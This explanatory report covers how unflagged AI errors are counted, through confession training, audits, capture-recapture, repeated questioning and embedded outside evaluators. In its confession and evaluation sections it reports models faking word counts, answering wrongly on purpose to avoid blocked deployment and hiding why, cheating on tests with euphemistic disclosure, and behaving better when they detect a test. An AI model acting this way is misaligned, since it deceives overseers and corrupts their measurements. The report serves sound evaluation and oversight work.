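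The disengagement rate depends on where the company tests, because a mile on an empty suburban road counts as much as a mile in a crowded city centre. It also depends on what the company tells its drivers. Suppose two companies each test an identical car for 10,000 miles, and each car would crash twice if nobody intervened. The first company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, so they do so 50 times and prevent both crashes. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure, so they take over ten times and prevent one crash. The second company reports a fifth as many disengagements, even though its car is the only one that crashes.

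### A separate reward for confessing

Developers face the same difficulty when they train a language model with rewards. If an admission lowers the model's score, training teaches the model to leave it out. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers a request, and the training program scores the answer as usual for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
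2. A system message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgement calls.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
4. This score trains only the confession. Admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the answer, and denying one doesn't raise it.

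The researchers used this procedure in 25% of the training, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the counts look right, although they weren't. In its confession, it listed the word counts as an instruction it had failed to follow.

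A model could also try to fool the second grader, which scores its confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty will usually earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the task grader with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on average. In the confession, a denial might also fool the confession grader half the time, but the model can instead show exactly how it cheated. If the grader accepts that account more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than denying.

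OpenAI tested this in the word-counting task by using a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to trick the grader with its answers, yet its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly 100% of its failures. This supports the argument, but the task was a favourable case because even a grader that counts badly can easily confirm a wrong word count once the model points it out.

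### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model had a 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and then not confessing (a "false negative"). This is a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it equals p(1 − s) in the notation used earlier.

The share of misbehaviour that the model left unconfessed is a different figure, 1 − s, and could be much larger, depending on how often the model misbehaved. The table assumes 1,000 responses, of which 44 contain unconfessed misbehaviour.

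| Responses with misbehaviour | Confessed | Not confessed | Share of misbehaviour not confessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 456 | 44 | 8.8% |
| 200 | 156 | 44 | 22% |
| 100 | 56 | 44 | 44% |
| 50 | 6 | 44 | 88% |

A model that rarely misbehaved could score 4.4% while hiding most of what it did. That probably isn't what happened on average here, since the tests were meant to provoke misbehaviour. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives the separate figures for five tests of hallucination:

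| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model hallucinated in 42.1% of these responses, including 2.9% in which it didn't confess, so it left about 7% of its hallucinations unconfessed. The four figures add up to 95.3%. If the remaining 4.7% of responses were all unconfessed hallucinations, the unconfessed share of hallucinations would be about 16%.

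An average can also hide a bad result. In 11 of the 12 tests across all kinds of misbehaviour, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved, but in the other test it confessed less than half the time.

### False confessions and sincere mistakes

In the hallucination tests, the model also confessed about 21% of the time when it hadn't hallucinated, and about 22% of all its confessions were false. A user who discarded every answer with a confession would lose about a fifth of the answers that had no hallucination.

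Models can confess falsely without any confession training. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four of these traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been partly true, because ordinary models sometimes invent citations. Still, someone comparing confession counts could easily mistake Llama's readiness to agree for worse behaviour.

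Confession training does little when the model believes its wrong answer. If it is sure that a 1923 treaty dates from 1921, it will honestly report that its answer is correct. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. A high confession rate for shortcuts the model knows it took is therefore poor evidence that it will catch factual errors, which may be what most users worry about.

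### Would a model confess what its grader can't see?

Critics argue that confession training rewards honesty only where the grader could have caught a lie. The grader can check an admission by verifying one specific claim, but to check a report that everything is fine, it has to look for the problem itself. For example, a grader might have a 1% chance of noticing a subtle trick but a 5% chance of wrongly marking an honest account of the trick as inaccurate. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model does better by keeping quiet. It could then learn to admit obvious faults and hide subtle ones, and its confessions would score very well in any test that used a similar grader.

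The OpenAI researchers answer that a model rarely knows exactly what its grader will miss, so confessing is the safer choice. They are exploring giving graders more computing time than the model and penalizing it more heavily for failing to confess tampering. They also hope that honest reporting will become a habit that carries over to cases no grader could check. Barak and colleagues concede that a model may answer questions honestly while leaving out problems nobody thought to ask about.

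This reply is convincing for blatant cheating, where the evidence is easy to show. It is much less convincing for subtle faults, which the word-counting experiment didn't test. A habit learned on easy cases may not extend to hard ones. The risk also grows as models get better at predicting what a grader will notice.

Critics also question whether the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly often before the training, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions at that stage. The gain may therefore have come from more thorough reports, a possibility the researchers accept. Barak and colleagues' own comparison fits this explanation, since training mainly replaced expressions of doubt with clear admissions when the model had misbehaved. Clearer admissions help anyone reading the reports, but they don't show what the model would do if it had a reason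 to lie.

Results on one test got worse after training. The model was told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, it often admitted that the answers were wrong but left out the most important fact, that it had given them to stay within the limit. Counting only admissions of wrong answers would have made this look like a success.

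Confession training could also fail if developers punish the behaviour that confessions reveal. ML Safety Newsletter warns that this would favour models that behave well, but also models that misbehave and lie about it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps the two kinds of training further apart. It puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour. This doesn't answer the critics' main objection, because someone still has to judge whether the reporter is telling the truth.

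### How much to pay for a flag

If a developer rewards flags directly, the size of the reward matters. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small models to check computer programs for bugs. A model earned a fixed reward for calling a program correct, even if the program had bugs. It earned a larger reward for calling a program buggy, but only if it also gave an input that made the program fail.

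Before this training, one of the models found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts. If answering "correct" earns 1 point, a working input has to earn more than 1 / 0.735, or about 1.4 points, to make looking for one worthwhile when the program is buggy. When the reward was well below this level, models learned to call buggy programs correct. At about 4 points, the two models called 48% and 55% of the correct programs buggy. The models were judging programs they hadn't written, but a developer who rewards a model for flagging its own errors also has to balance missed errors against false alarms.

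Rewarding a model for abstaining can also make it abstain too often or too rarely. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to solve mazes or retreat to a safe square. Solving the maze earned 1 point and an error earned nothing. When retreating earned 0.4 points, models trained with standard methods soon always retreated. When it earned 0.1, a model trained with one of these methods almost never retreated.

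Arora and colleagues then changed the training method so that the model kept some incentive to solve the task even when it retreated nearly every time. On AIME competition problems, their most cautious language model's error rate fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the comparison model attempted every problem, it got about 21% right, while the cautious one got about 18% right and declined about 73%. Because the cautious model flagged so many more problems, about two thirds of the answers it did give were right, up from a fifth.

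### Reports that nobody rewards

Training can change how often a model flags its errors even when the reward ignores the flags. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had learned to report its failures on arithmetic puzzles and trained it to solve more of them, in 20 separate runs that differed only in their random settings. The reward ignored the reports. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

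The average admission rate fell slightly, from 68% before training to 63% afterwards, but half of the models had a higher rate than the original. Even a change in how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly altered rounding, moved the rate from 19% to 85%. A change in the flag rate between two versions of a model may therefore be an accident of training. The researchers made the reports more consistent by penalizing the model for drifting from its original behaviour when it failed, though this lowered the small models' success rates.

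Among released models, those that disclose more have tended to behave better. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 44 model versions on tasks where the instructions conflicted with the tests, so that an agent could pass by cheating. Versions that cheated less were more likely to report the conflict (correlation −0.74). An automatic keyword search found such a report in 73% of the honest episodes and 18.5% of those with cheating. But the search missed many reports, and corrected estimates put the shares at about 83% and 51%, so a user who took a report as proof of honest work would often be wrong.

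Confusion can't explain most of the silence when agents cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied 467 episodes of cheating. Two AI judges agreed that the agent knew what it was doing in 97% of the episodes, but that it at least partly disclosed the cheating in only 55%. Many of the disclosures used neutral terms such as "compatibility value", which named the special treatment without admitting that it broke the rules. OpenAI's researchers asked for a full confession, so their finding that missed confessions come from confusion may hold only when someone asks for one.

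### When the count stops being informative

A flag count becomes unreliable when someone is judged by it and can change the flags more easily than the errors. Without preventing any errors, a nurse can stay silent about an error, a laboratory can widen its control limits, and a developer can train a model to sound more certain. Benchmarks that reward guessing already encourage developers to train models this way.

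Suppose System B's developer starts to penalize flags, and the flag rate halves from 11.6% to 5.8%. Either of these changes would produce that fall:

| What changed | Underlying error rate | Catch rate | Flag rate | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the penalty) | 20% | 50% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| The system makes fewer errors | 7.9% | 50% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| The system admits fewer errors | 20% | 21% | 5.8% | 16.8% |

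The developer would see the same improvement in both cases, but in one of them users would face four times as many unflagged errors. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model of training, where penalizing detected cheating reduces the number of detections whether the AI system has stopped cheating or learned to hide it.

OpenAI's separate reward removes this pressure during training, but not after release. If customers choose the model with the fewest confessions, or a regulator treats each confession as a violation, the developer has a reason to train for shorter confessions or stop publishing them. If customers prefer the model with the most confessions, the developer has a reason to train for false ones. An engineer who uses each confession to find and fix a fault creates neither incentive, so confessions can be useful for repairing a model even if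 they are misleading for ranking it. Once a penalty or reward depends on the number of flags, a change in that number is weak evidence about errors until someone has checked the unflagged outputs too.

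## How can the errors that nobody flagged be counted?

Checking every unflagged output would give an exact count of the missed errors, but few teams have time for it. They can instead check a random sample, compare what two checkers find, or ask the system the same questions again.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs that the system didn't flag.
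2. Have someone who can establish the right answers check each one.
3. Divide the errors found by the sample size. This estimates the residual error rate, and multiplying it by the number of unflagged outputs estimates how many errors the system missed.
4. Check the flagged outputs too, and add the real errors among them to get the underlying error rate and the catch rate.

Systems A and B both flag 11.6% of their outputs, but only 0.23% of A's unflagged outputs are wrong, compared with 11.3% of B's. An audit of 300 unflagged outputs should therefore find about 0.7 errors for A and 34 for B. These counts are very unlikely to overlap by chance, since B's would fall between 23 and 45 about 95% of the time and A's would reach five less than once in 1,000 audits. Even an audit of 50 outputs would usually be enough to tell the systems apart, because it would find at least two errors 98% of the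 time for B and less than 1% of the time for A.

Suppose the auditor finds 34 errors in B's sample. That scales up to about 100 missed errors across all 884 unflagged outputs. If 100 of the 116 flagged outputs are also wrong, the system made about 200 errors in 1,000 outputs and flagged about half of them.

The auditor's accuracy matters most when errors are rare. An auditor who wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs would add about three false errors to A's 0.7 real ones, raising the estimated rate from 0.23% to 1.2%. B's estimate would rise only from 11.3% to 12.2%. A second expert can quickly recheck the few outputs that the auditor rejected. Finding errors that the auditor missed takes much more work, because the second expert has to recheck the whole sample.

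### What a clean audit proves

An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove there are none. If a share r of the unflagged outputs is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a tester can say with 95% confidence that r is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a tester checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, the limit is 1%.

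The cost rises quickly as the limit gets stricter:

| Error rate to rule out | Outputs to check without finding an error | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

Even a good system's sample can easily contain an error. The auditor needs 600 outputs without an error to rule out a rate of 0.5%. System A's rate is less than half of 0.5%, but there is only about a 26% chance that 600 of its outputs will contain no errors. If the auditor finds one error in 300 outputs instead of none, the upper limit on the rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

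Estimating the total from a handful of errors is also unreliable. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2017), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, tried this on a list of 858 restaurant records, some of which described the same restaurant. Of the 367,653 possible pairs of records, 106 were duplicates. They drew four random samples of about 7,300 pairs each and checked them against the known answers, but the estimates still depended heavily on the sample. A sample of that size contains about two duplicates on average, though about one in eight would contain none, and each duplicate found adds about 50 to the estimated total.

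According to Chung and colleagues, a small sample may not be representative, but a large one takes so much work to check that nobody can be sure the checkers found every error.

A tester who knows where errors are likely can find more of them by sampling more heavily there. Suppose a tenth of a system's unflagged outputs cite a court case and 5% of those are wrong, compared with 0.1% of the rest. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 outputs with citations, of which one or two would be wrong. Sampling 150 from each group would instead turn up seven or eight errors. To estimate the overall error rate, the tester then has to weight each group's rate by its share of the unflagged outputs, which gives 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%.

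### Comparing two checkers

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population, including the animals they never see. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and release them. Later they catch 80 fish and find that 20 have marks. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish, so the lake holds about 400.

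The same reasoning works for errors:

1. Two checkers examine the same outputs without seeing each other's findings.
2. Someone removes the false findings and works out which errors both checkers found.
3. If the checkers found n₁ and n₂ errors and m of them were the same, the estimated total is:

total errors = n₁ × n₂ / m

The system's own flags can serve as one of the two lists. System B correctly flags 100 errors. If an outside checker who can't see the flags finds 120 errors, including 60 of those 100, the estimated total is 100 × 120 / 60 = 200. This is the true number, although the system and the checker found only 160 between them.

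The formula assumes that one checker finding an error doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. This assumption fails when some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose a report contains 50 easy errors, each of which either checker has an 80% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones with a 10% chance. Each checker finds about 45, and they share about 32 or 33, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 62 instead of 100.

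### A test with 150 planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides counts for checking the formula against a known total. The experiment used ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by an AI model identified in the run logs as Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, one of each of five types. Song then had several models review the material. For one pair of reviews, Song gave the same instructions to Claude in a fresh session and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

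| | Errors |
|---|---|
| Planted | 150 |
| Found by Claude | 56 |
| Found by GPT-5.4 | 64 |
| Found by both | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 85 |
| Missed by both | 65 |

Song didn't apply capture–recapture, but the published counts are enough to do so. The formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, almost a third below the actual 150. The estimate of errors not yet found is much worse. Subtracting the 85 already found from 102 leaves about 17, but there were 65.

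If the two reviews had been independent, they would have shared about 24 errors instead of 35. Part of the excess arises because some errors are harder to find than others. Across Song's sessions, Claude found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the errors that involved missing context, and GPT-5.4 found 58% and 26%. If the models had been independent within each of the five types of error, these differences alone would have lowered the estimate to about 128. This figure is rough because GPT-5.4's rates come from reviews in which it also saw the original request. Errors of the same type can also differ in difficulty, which may explain much of the rest of the excess.

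Using the same model twice gave a worse estimate. Two other Claude reviews found 37 and 29 of the planted errors and covered 45 between them, so 21 were found by both. The formula gives about 51 errors, a third of the true number. Using two different models is therefore better, although they can make the same mistakes too.

The experiment's weaknesses include having a single author, using only 30 items and relying on planted errors. Song couldn't check the Claude reviews against the model's raw output, and nobody manually checked the program that matched findings to errors. That program could credit a reviewer just for pointing to the right line, which may have exaggerated the overlap and lowered the estimate. It may also have missed correct findings that Claude wrote in English, because the material was in Korean. If it missed them at random, though, n₁ and m would have fallen by the same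 proportion, leaving the estimate about the same.

### What software inspection adds

Software engineers have used capture–recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a design, according to Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. In the first study, Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 review sessions but couldn't check the estimates because nobody knew the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues later solved this problem by putting real defects back into four documents. The writers had made these defects themselves, or someone had found them later in development. An AI developer could do the same with past mistakes, which would be more realistic than invented errors.

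Inspectors also have to decide whether two findings describe the same defect. This can be hard when one reviewer writes "the total is wrong" and another writes "the tax rate is out of date". Gadrich and Katriel show how to avoid matching altogether. They use only the number of defects that each inspector finds in each item:

defects per item = (first inspector's average × second inspector's average) / covariance

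The covariance measures how much the two counts rise and fall together from item to item. In simulations with ten defects per item and inspectors who found 40% and 70% of them, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 2.5 with 100 items and 1.0 with 500. But the method assumes that defects are spread randomly across the items. If some items have many more defects than others, that also makes the counts rise together, and the estimate comes out too low.

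### False findings inflate the estimate

A false finding raises the estimate, which is the opposite of what a shared preference for easy errors does. It adds to one checker's list, but the other checker rarely makes the same mistake, so m hardly changes. Ecologists face the same problem when they identify animals from genetic samples. A laboratory error can create a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, which makes the population look larger.

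Takamatsu and colleagues worked out that when one list is complete and the other contains false entries, the estimate is too high by a factor of one divided by precision, the share of the second list that is correct. They illustrated this by counting references between parts of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A simple text search with a precision of 81.8% gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number, and a better one with a precision of 87.4% gave an estimate 1.14 times the true number. The simple search found only 16.1% of the real references and the better one 45.2%, but these shares did not affect the estimates.

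When both lists contain false findings, the two factors multiply. In Song's experiment, only about 30% of the models' findings matched a planted error. If nobody had removed the rest and none of them had appeared on both lists, the estimate would have been over 1,000 errors instead of 102. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real defects that nobody had planted, but a tester would have to check them to know. Even a plausible estimate may result from two large biases that cancel out.

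When several checkers each list the errors they find, statisticians can estimate how many errors remain from the number that only one checker found. Chung and colleagues found that a few false findings can badly distort such estimates, because a false finding usually appears on only one list and so looks like a real error that is hard to find. They got more stable results by tracking how often the majority's verdict on a record changed as more people checked it.

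### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a question has only one right answer and two replies disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A tester can therefore find some errors without knowing the right answers.

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions twice, each time in a new conversation, and gets different answers to six of them. At least six of the 200 answers, or 3%, must be wrong. The true number could be higher, because the model can also give the same wrong answer twice.

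The next table shows how often repeating a question exposes a problem with it, assuming the model makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong.

| How often the model gets the question wrong | Answers differ in 5 tries | Answers differ in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 41% | 88% |
| 50% of the time | 94% | Over 99% |
| 90% of the time | 41% | 88% |
| Every time | 0% | 0% |

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that measures how often models get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes its 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four similar questions. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a model gives four answers to each prompt and passes a family only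 if all 16 are right.

| Model | Families with every answer right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 models | 18.6% |

Astra answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once. If its errors had been spread evenly and at random, it would have passed about 70% of the families, since 0.978 to the power of 16 is 0.70. It passed many more, so its errors must have been concentrated in a minority of families. A correct answer to a question from one of those families is weak evidence that the next answer will be correct.

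The exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The questions also weren't trivial for people, who averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, so the results may be weak evidence about text-only tasks.

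### Errors that repetition can't find

Kelly and colleagues had an answer key, so they could also have spotted a model that gave the same wrong answer every time. Without a key, testers can't detect such an error by repeating the question, and it may be common. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Students in a graduate course had collected the answers by putting each question to a model 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the science cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

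Treating disagreement among GPT-4.1's answers as a flag would have missed most of its errors. Its majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, including about 37% of all cases where it was wrong with high agreement. A user who checked only the cases with less agreement would have caught about 29% of the errors. The questions were very hard and the model is old, but Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check of Claude Opus 4.7. Agreement still correlated somewhat with accuracy in every group Ding tested, so it is some evidence, though weak, that an answer is right.

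Larger models may not solve this. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for wrong answers that stayed the same across 15 further tries. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied from try to try became much rarer as the models grew, while stable errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A method that flags answers when repeated tries disagree had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the varying errors, but 0.36 to 0.54 for the stable ones, roughly what guessing would achieve.

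Stable errors also occur outside question-and-answer tests. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models selected genes from experimental data using a statistical threshold. They gave almost identical lists every time, but some of those lists shared no genes with the correct one.

Rewording a question may expose some stable errors, because a model that relies on a particular phrase could change its answer. It won't help if the model has learned a wrong fact.

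### Choosing a method

| Situation | Best method | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| An expert can check the outputs and errors aren't very rare | Random audit | An estimate with a known margin of error |
| Long documents or programs with many errors in each | Two different checkers | Probably too low, even after someone removes the false findings |
| Short answers that nobody can check | Repeated questions | A minimum that leaves out stable errors |
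| Rare but serious errors | A larger audit of the riskiest outputs | An estimate for those outputs only |

A random audit is the best choice whenever someone can establish the right answers, because it works no matter why the system missed an error. Asking each question several times can make the audit more efficient. Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions five times each, takes the first reply as its answer, and finds that the replies to 80 questions vary. An expert checks the first reply to all 80 and finds 50 errors, then checks a random 300 of the other 920 and finds six. At that rate, the 920 contain about 18 errors. The model therefore got about 68 of the 1,000 questions wrong, and the expert had to check only 380 answers to estimate this.

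## How independent are the outside checks on AI systems?

The reliability of an audit of unflagged outputs depends on the auditor. Another AI model may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. If the auditor is an outside organisation, the developer may control what it can see and publish. A system may also detect a test and behave better than it does in ordinary use. An outside check can avoid one of these problems and still have the others.

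### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Song cites a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Part of the excess is unsurprising, since question writers often include a wrong option that tempts almost everyone.

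When two models tend to make the same mistakes, for whatever reason, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose each model gets 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors are unrelated, about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If instead both are wrong on 12% of the questions, and they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, about 9% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

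Kim and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, so independent AI checkers may become harder to find as models improve. Using a different model still helps somewhat. In Song's experiment with planted errors, the findings of two reviews overlapped by 52.2% when the same model wrote both and by 37% to 46% when different models wrote them.

Averaging the results of several similar models reduces the errors peculiar to each model but not the ones they share. Suppose three AI judges each miss 20% of a chatbot's errors. If their misses were unrelated, only 0.8% of the errors (0.2³) would get past all three. But if 15% of the errors are of a kind that none of the judges can detect, at least 15% will get past them, even with a fourth judge that has the same weakness.

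*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a real evaluation of a system that supports doctors' decisions about children. Panels of AI judges agreed with doctors no more closely than the best single judge did. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the doctors, which is what shared errors would produce. When asked only to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe.

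A high rate of agreement with doctors can hide this kind of failure. In an example that Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed, a judge agrees with doctors on 90 of 100 AI-written notes. Of the other ten, it passes five that are unsafe and fails five that are safe. The judge has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there are 50 of them, but none if there are only five.

AI judges also tend to favor text from their own model family, which is another reason not to use a model to grade others in its family.

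A checker from a different model family may be bad at finding errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers and had two open models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when told to cross-check the papers' claims. The table gives their catch rates for three kinds of error when they had only the text and the ordinary instructions.

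| Planted error | Pixtral Large | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 28% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 36% | 1% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% |

Neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls in a paper whose tables show it rising, so a panel of the two would have missed them all. Pixtral's lead on the other errors may partly come from a lack of independence, because it also proposed the planted errors and graded whether each review had found them. Alharbi rechecked 63 of the grades and agreed with 92.1%, which makes biased grading less likely, but Pixtral may still have found the errors it proposed easier to spot. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than either and may well catch more errors.

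### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can check a proof in place of another language model. Lean is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Unless the checker itself has a bug, it rejects every invalid step, however persuasive the step or confident its author.

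The checker doesn't verify that the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose a developer wants a proof that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in increasing order. The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input, so the checker will accept a proof for a program that always returns an empty list.

A proof checker might not have caught the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. It would reject a step that depended on such an error, but if the wrong sign were in the statement of the theorem, it could accept a valid proof of the wrong result. The ordinary text of a paper can also contain mistakes that its formal version doesn't.

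People therefore still have to read the statement and definitions, look for extra assumptions, and make sure the author left no step unproved. This is usually far less work than checking a long proof line by line. It is best done by someone who didn't write the statement, because a model that writes both the statement and the proof can put the same misunderstanding into each.

Most of what AI systems produce contains no formal statement for a proof checker to verify. A proof checker can confirm that a drug dose was calculated correctly from a given formula, but not that the doctor's letter listed every drug the patient takes.

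### Questions that a model has seen before

A model can do well on a public test because its training data contained the answers. Testers can check for this by keeping some questions private and comparing the scores. Artificial Analysis did so for 86 models when it launched the new version of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. Net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower on a scale from −100 to 100.

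The average difference is more useful here than the correlation. If every model had gained ten points by memorising public questions, the correlation could still be almost perfect, but the public scores would be ten points higher. The result therefore makes widespread memorisation unlikely, unless the public questions happened to be harder. It is weaker evidence about any one model, because a ten-point gain from memorised answers in a single model would raise the average across all 86 by only about 0.12 points. A buyer should therefore compare the two scores of the model they are considering.

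Keeping test questions private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still detect that it is being tested. A short factual question with an instruction to answer only if confident looks like part of a benchmark, even if it has never been published.

### Models that behave differently in tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI showed how awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour. In the confessions experiment described earlier, for example, a model sometimes answered wrongly on purpose after learning that a high score would prevent its release.

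Suppose an agent cheats on 10% of ordinary tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and never cheats when it recognises one. A tester would measure a cheating rate of 2%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. Similarly, blood-lead laboratories produced about four times as many unacceptable results on disguised samples as on samples they knew were tests.

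Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they can't be sure that a capable model is fooled. If they have access to its raw reasoning, they can look for signs that it suspected a test, but it may suspect one without writing that down. A better approach is to examine records of real work. Apollo Research plans to check whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use, and whether tests can provoke them to. This work requires access that only the developer can give.

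### Working inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some problems, because a model can do harm while the company is using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone.

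In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised closer outside assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

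A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the nonprofit's terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for the others.

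| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, with access to internal tools and systems | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, with a team of six for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
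| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI's general terms on redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own tests detect problems such as deception, over six weeks | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, plus redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | It will publish findings, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

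METR's work at OpenAI is the closest to an audit of unflagged outputs, because it will look for failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI agreed on which training run METR would examine, but METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce has less freedom, because OpenAI must approve the staff it sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. But Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

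Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised assessors access like an employee's, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx points out that employees can tell assessors what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

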